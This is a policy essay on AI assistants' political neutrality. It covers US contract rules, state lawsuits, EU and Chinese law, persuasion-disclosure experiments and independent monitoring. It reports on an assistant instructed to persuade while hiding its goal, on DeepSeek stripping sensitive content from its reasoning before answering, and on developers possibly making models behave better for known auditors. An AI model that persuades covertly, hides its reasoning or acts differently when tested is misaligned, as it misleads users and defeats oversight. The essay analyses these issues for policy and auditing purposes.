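The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that most of the disputed wording has been removed and that contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to have their models give accurate and objective answers. But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend its use at any time. Contractors have seven days to tell the government, but not the public, about a change that materially increases bias. The law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says that the clause is a temporary departure from GSA's regulations and that a formal rulemaking will follow.

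OpenAI and Anthropic both published neutrality tests in the months after the order. Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, so the order can't have started that work, though it may have encouraged the company to publicise it. The rules could also affect ordinary users if a company supplies the same model to everyone. But a company could, with little effort, write a separate system prompt for government customers and leave the public's default unchanged.

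### The states and the First Amendment

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over chatbots' answers to a request to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding ...". ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Bailey cited Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem and treated the ranking as a factual error that might amount to consumer fraud. But how much the embassy move should count in such a ranking is a matter of judgement.

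Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* contrasts Bailey's letters with subpoenas that Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, had sent to 16 technology companies. Jordan wanted to know whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products, while Bailey was in effect complaining that companies hadn't censored their products enough.

xAI sued over a Colorado law about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, arguing that it would force the company to change Grok's output to fit the state's view of fairness, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and said that laws like Colorado's "promote ideological bias". Enforcement was paused while xAI sought an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*), and the state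 had repealed the law by July 2026 (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, still cited Colorado's law that month in a proposed policy statement. It warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with such state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explains that the risk arises when the company doesn't disclose the change. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that secretly changed its political defaults for its own reasons. But a policy statement only explains how an agency reads existing law, so even a final version would create no new duty.

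American courts would probably reject a direct order that AI assistants be neutral. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects to the FTC's proposal on the basis of *Moody* and a 2011 case that protected video games.

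It is less certain whether an assistant's answers count as anyone's speech. Nobody at OpenAI reads a ChatGPT answer before the user does, and in 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output was protected speech. But a developer's written instructions about political answers look much more like an editor's decisions, and a neutrality law would have to control those instructions.

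The government has more freedom as a customer because it can choose what to buy for its own staff. But it normally can't use a contract to control what a company expresses outside the contracted work, so a clause dictating ChatGPT's answers to the public would be much easier to challenge than the GSA's clause.

### What European law covers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An answer about the minimum wage that discusses pay before jobs would almost certainly fall outside the ban. The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, which brings extra duties, but a general assistant is not intended for that purpose.

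The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help them comply, lists harmful manipulation as one of four such risks and describes it as strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations. An unintended slant doesn't easily fit that description, because nobody is pursuing a strategy. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on these models.

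The Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating default framing. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes", reduce the risks, pay for a yearly independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data. These duties don't require a service to be neutral, and they apply only after the Commission has designated it. X is a designated platform, so its duties cover Grok's replies there. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began examining whether to designate it.

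Regulators have been blunter about voting advice. Shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established voting-advice sites. In 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA, whatever the fictitious voter's opinions. As with the error the Danish researchers found, shifting every answer to the left or right would not fix this. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice and urged the companies to stop them from giving it.

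### What China's rules do to answers

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. Services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

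A technical standard from 2024 turned these principles into a test. A developer had to write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample. The developer also had to write at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and heroes, and the model could refuse no more than 5% of those. A developer therefore couldn't comply by blocking politics altogether, because the model had to discuss the political system in terms the authorities accepted. A similar national standard replaced this one in November 2025.

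In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and less accurate. Chinese models refused more often than American ones even when asked in English, which suggests that censored Chinese training text isn't the only cause. The models tested are now old, so the percentages may have changed.

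Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara (2025) gave DeepSeek 646 sensitive prompts and compared its final answers with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. DeepSeek often included sensitive material in its reasoning, then left it out of the answer or softened the wording, especially for references to government accountability and collective action. Users can see when an assistant refuses to answer, but someone who read only the answer would have no way of knowing about these changes.

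### Who gets to define neutral

The case for public rules is that a few companies can change what hundreds of millions of people read about politics, and users cannot see or vote on the change. Bailey makes a version of this argument when he calls biased chatbots a violation of public trust. Competition may not help, because rival assistants trained on similar text can share a slant.

The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, argues that Trump's order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

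Concern about neutrality requirements is hard to dismiss, because a government that can impose them can also define neutrality. Trump's order includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model's output ideological. How far systemic racism explains differences in income is contested, and an assistant that presented both sides could look biased to an official who took the order literally. A later president could replace "DEI" with "climate denial" or "Christian nationalism", leave the rest of the order unchanged, and hold models to a different definition of neutrality.

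Taking DEI out of the contract clause doesn't solve this problem, because "unsolicited ideological content" is vague enough to cover almost anything an official dislikes. A company that could lose a contract at any time has reason to guess what that might be. American companies can sue or refuse to sell to the government, while Chinese developers can't realistically do either. But rules are safer when they don't require officials to judge political answers.

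### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this kind of disclosure in the week before the rule took effect. Their British participants each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a version of GPT-5.6 that presented itself as outreach from a campaign. It had instructions to persuade with facts and hide its goal. A control group saw no notice, a second group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for.

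Disclosing the instructions halved the shift in opinion. The label alone made no detectable difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points out of 100 in either direction. Disclosing the instructions reduced the estimated shift on all 60 issues, although the researchers had picked issues on which people were easy to persuade.

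*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a more general warning. Reed Orchinik and David Rand told participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5, and some were also told which side the model would take. Overall, the warnings cut persuasion by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). Naming the side made no detectable difference, and trust in AI did not fall significantly.

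The estimate of "about half" is uncertain. Warnings reduced the shift in opinion by an average of 2.1 points, which is only a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift in the control groups. The two calculations weight the comparisons differently. But a quarter may be too low, because some of the 8.4 points probably wasn't persuasion, and no warning could have prevented that part. The model usually argued against people's starting views, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer twice.

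Neither remedy transfers easily to default framing. Both experiments used a model instructed to persuade, and an ordinary assistant has no such instructions to disclose. A developer that doesn't know its model leans can't tell users which way it leans. A general warning could still help, but it might also make users discount accurate answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of intent to be binding and auditable, since a company that hides its purpose could also lie about it.

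### Catching a covert change

Other proposals would let outsiders see what a developer has done, such as quietly making its assistant favour one side on taxes by editing the system prompt or retraining the model.

| Measure | Would it reveal an edited prompt? | Would it reveal a retrained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the system prompt | Yes, if the text is complete and up to date | No |
| Publishing the behaviour specification | Only if the company rewrites it too | Only if the company rewrites it too |
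| Notice of changes | Only if the company reports it honestly | Only if the company reports it honestly |
| Daily independent tests | Yes, if they include tax questions | Yes, if they include tax questions |
| Researchers' access to usage data | Yes, after a delay | Yes, after a delay |
| AI labels and general warnings | No | No |

Companies can easily publish their prompts, but Grok's published prompt was apparently only part of the text that reached the model. A specification is more useful for holding a company to its promises than for catching a secret change, since a company hiding a change would not update the specification. The GSA's seven-day notice has a similar weakness, because the contractor decides whether a change has materially increased bias. A public, dated log of changes would still help testers match a shift in their results to a particular update.

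Independent testing is the only measure in the table that could catch either change within days without the company's cooperation. A monitoring group could ask each assistant the same questions every day and record, for instance, how many answers open with one side's argument. The group wouldn't need to define neutrality to detect a change, because it would compare each day's answers with those from the day before.

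The smallest change a group could detect depends on how many answers it collects. If half of 200 answers opened with the case for higher taxes, chance alone could easily move that share by up to 10 percentage points from one day to the next. With 2,000 answers, it could move by about 3 points. A group that flagged every daily change above these thresholds would still get about 18 false alarms per assistant each year, so it should repeat the test before announcing anything.

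The group would also need to look like ordinary users. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, and a developer could similarly make its assistant behave better for a known auditor's account. Testers would therefore need many accounts with different histories, which developers' terms of service may forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith. A government could require that promise without taking a view on the assistants' answers.

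Test questions would still miss a change that affected only certain users, such as people whose saved history suggests they are undecided. To find such a change, researchers would need to see real conversations, which contain medical worries, family arguments and other things people wouldn't want a researcher to read. A company could instead run the researchers' scoring program on its own servers and release only the totals, but someone independent would have to check that it had run the program on all the conversations.
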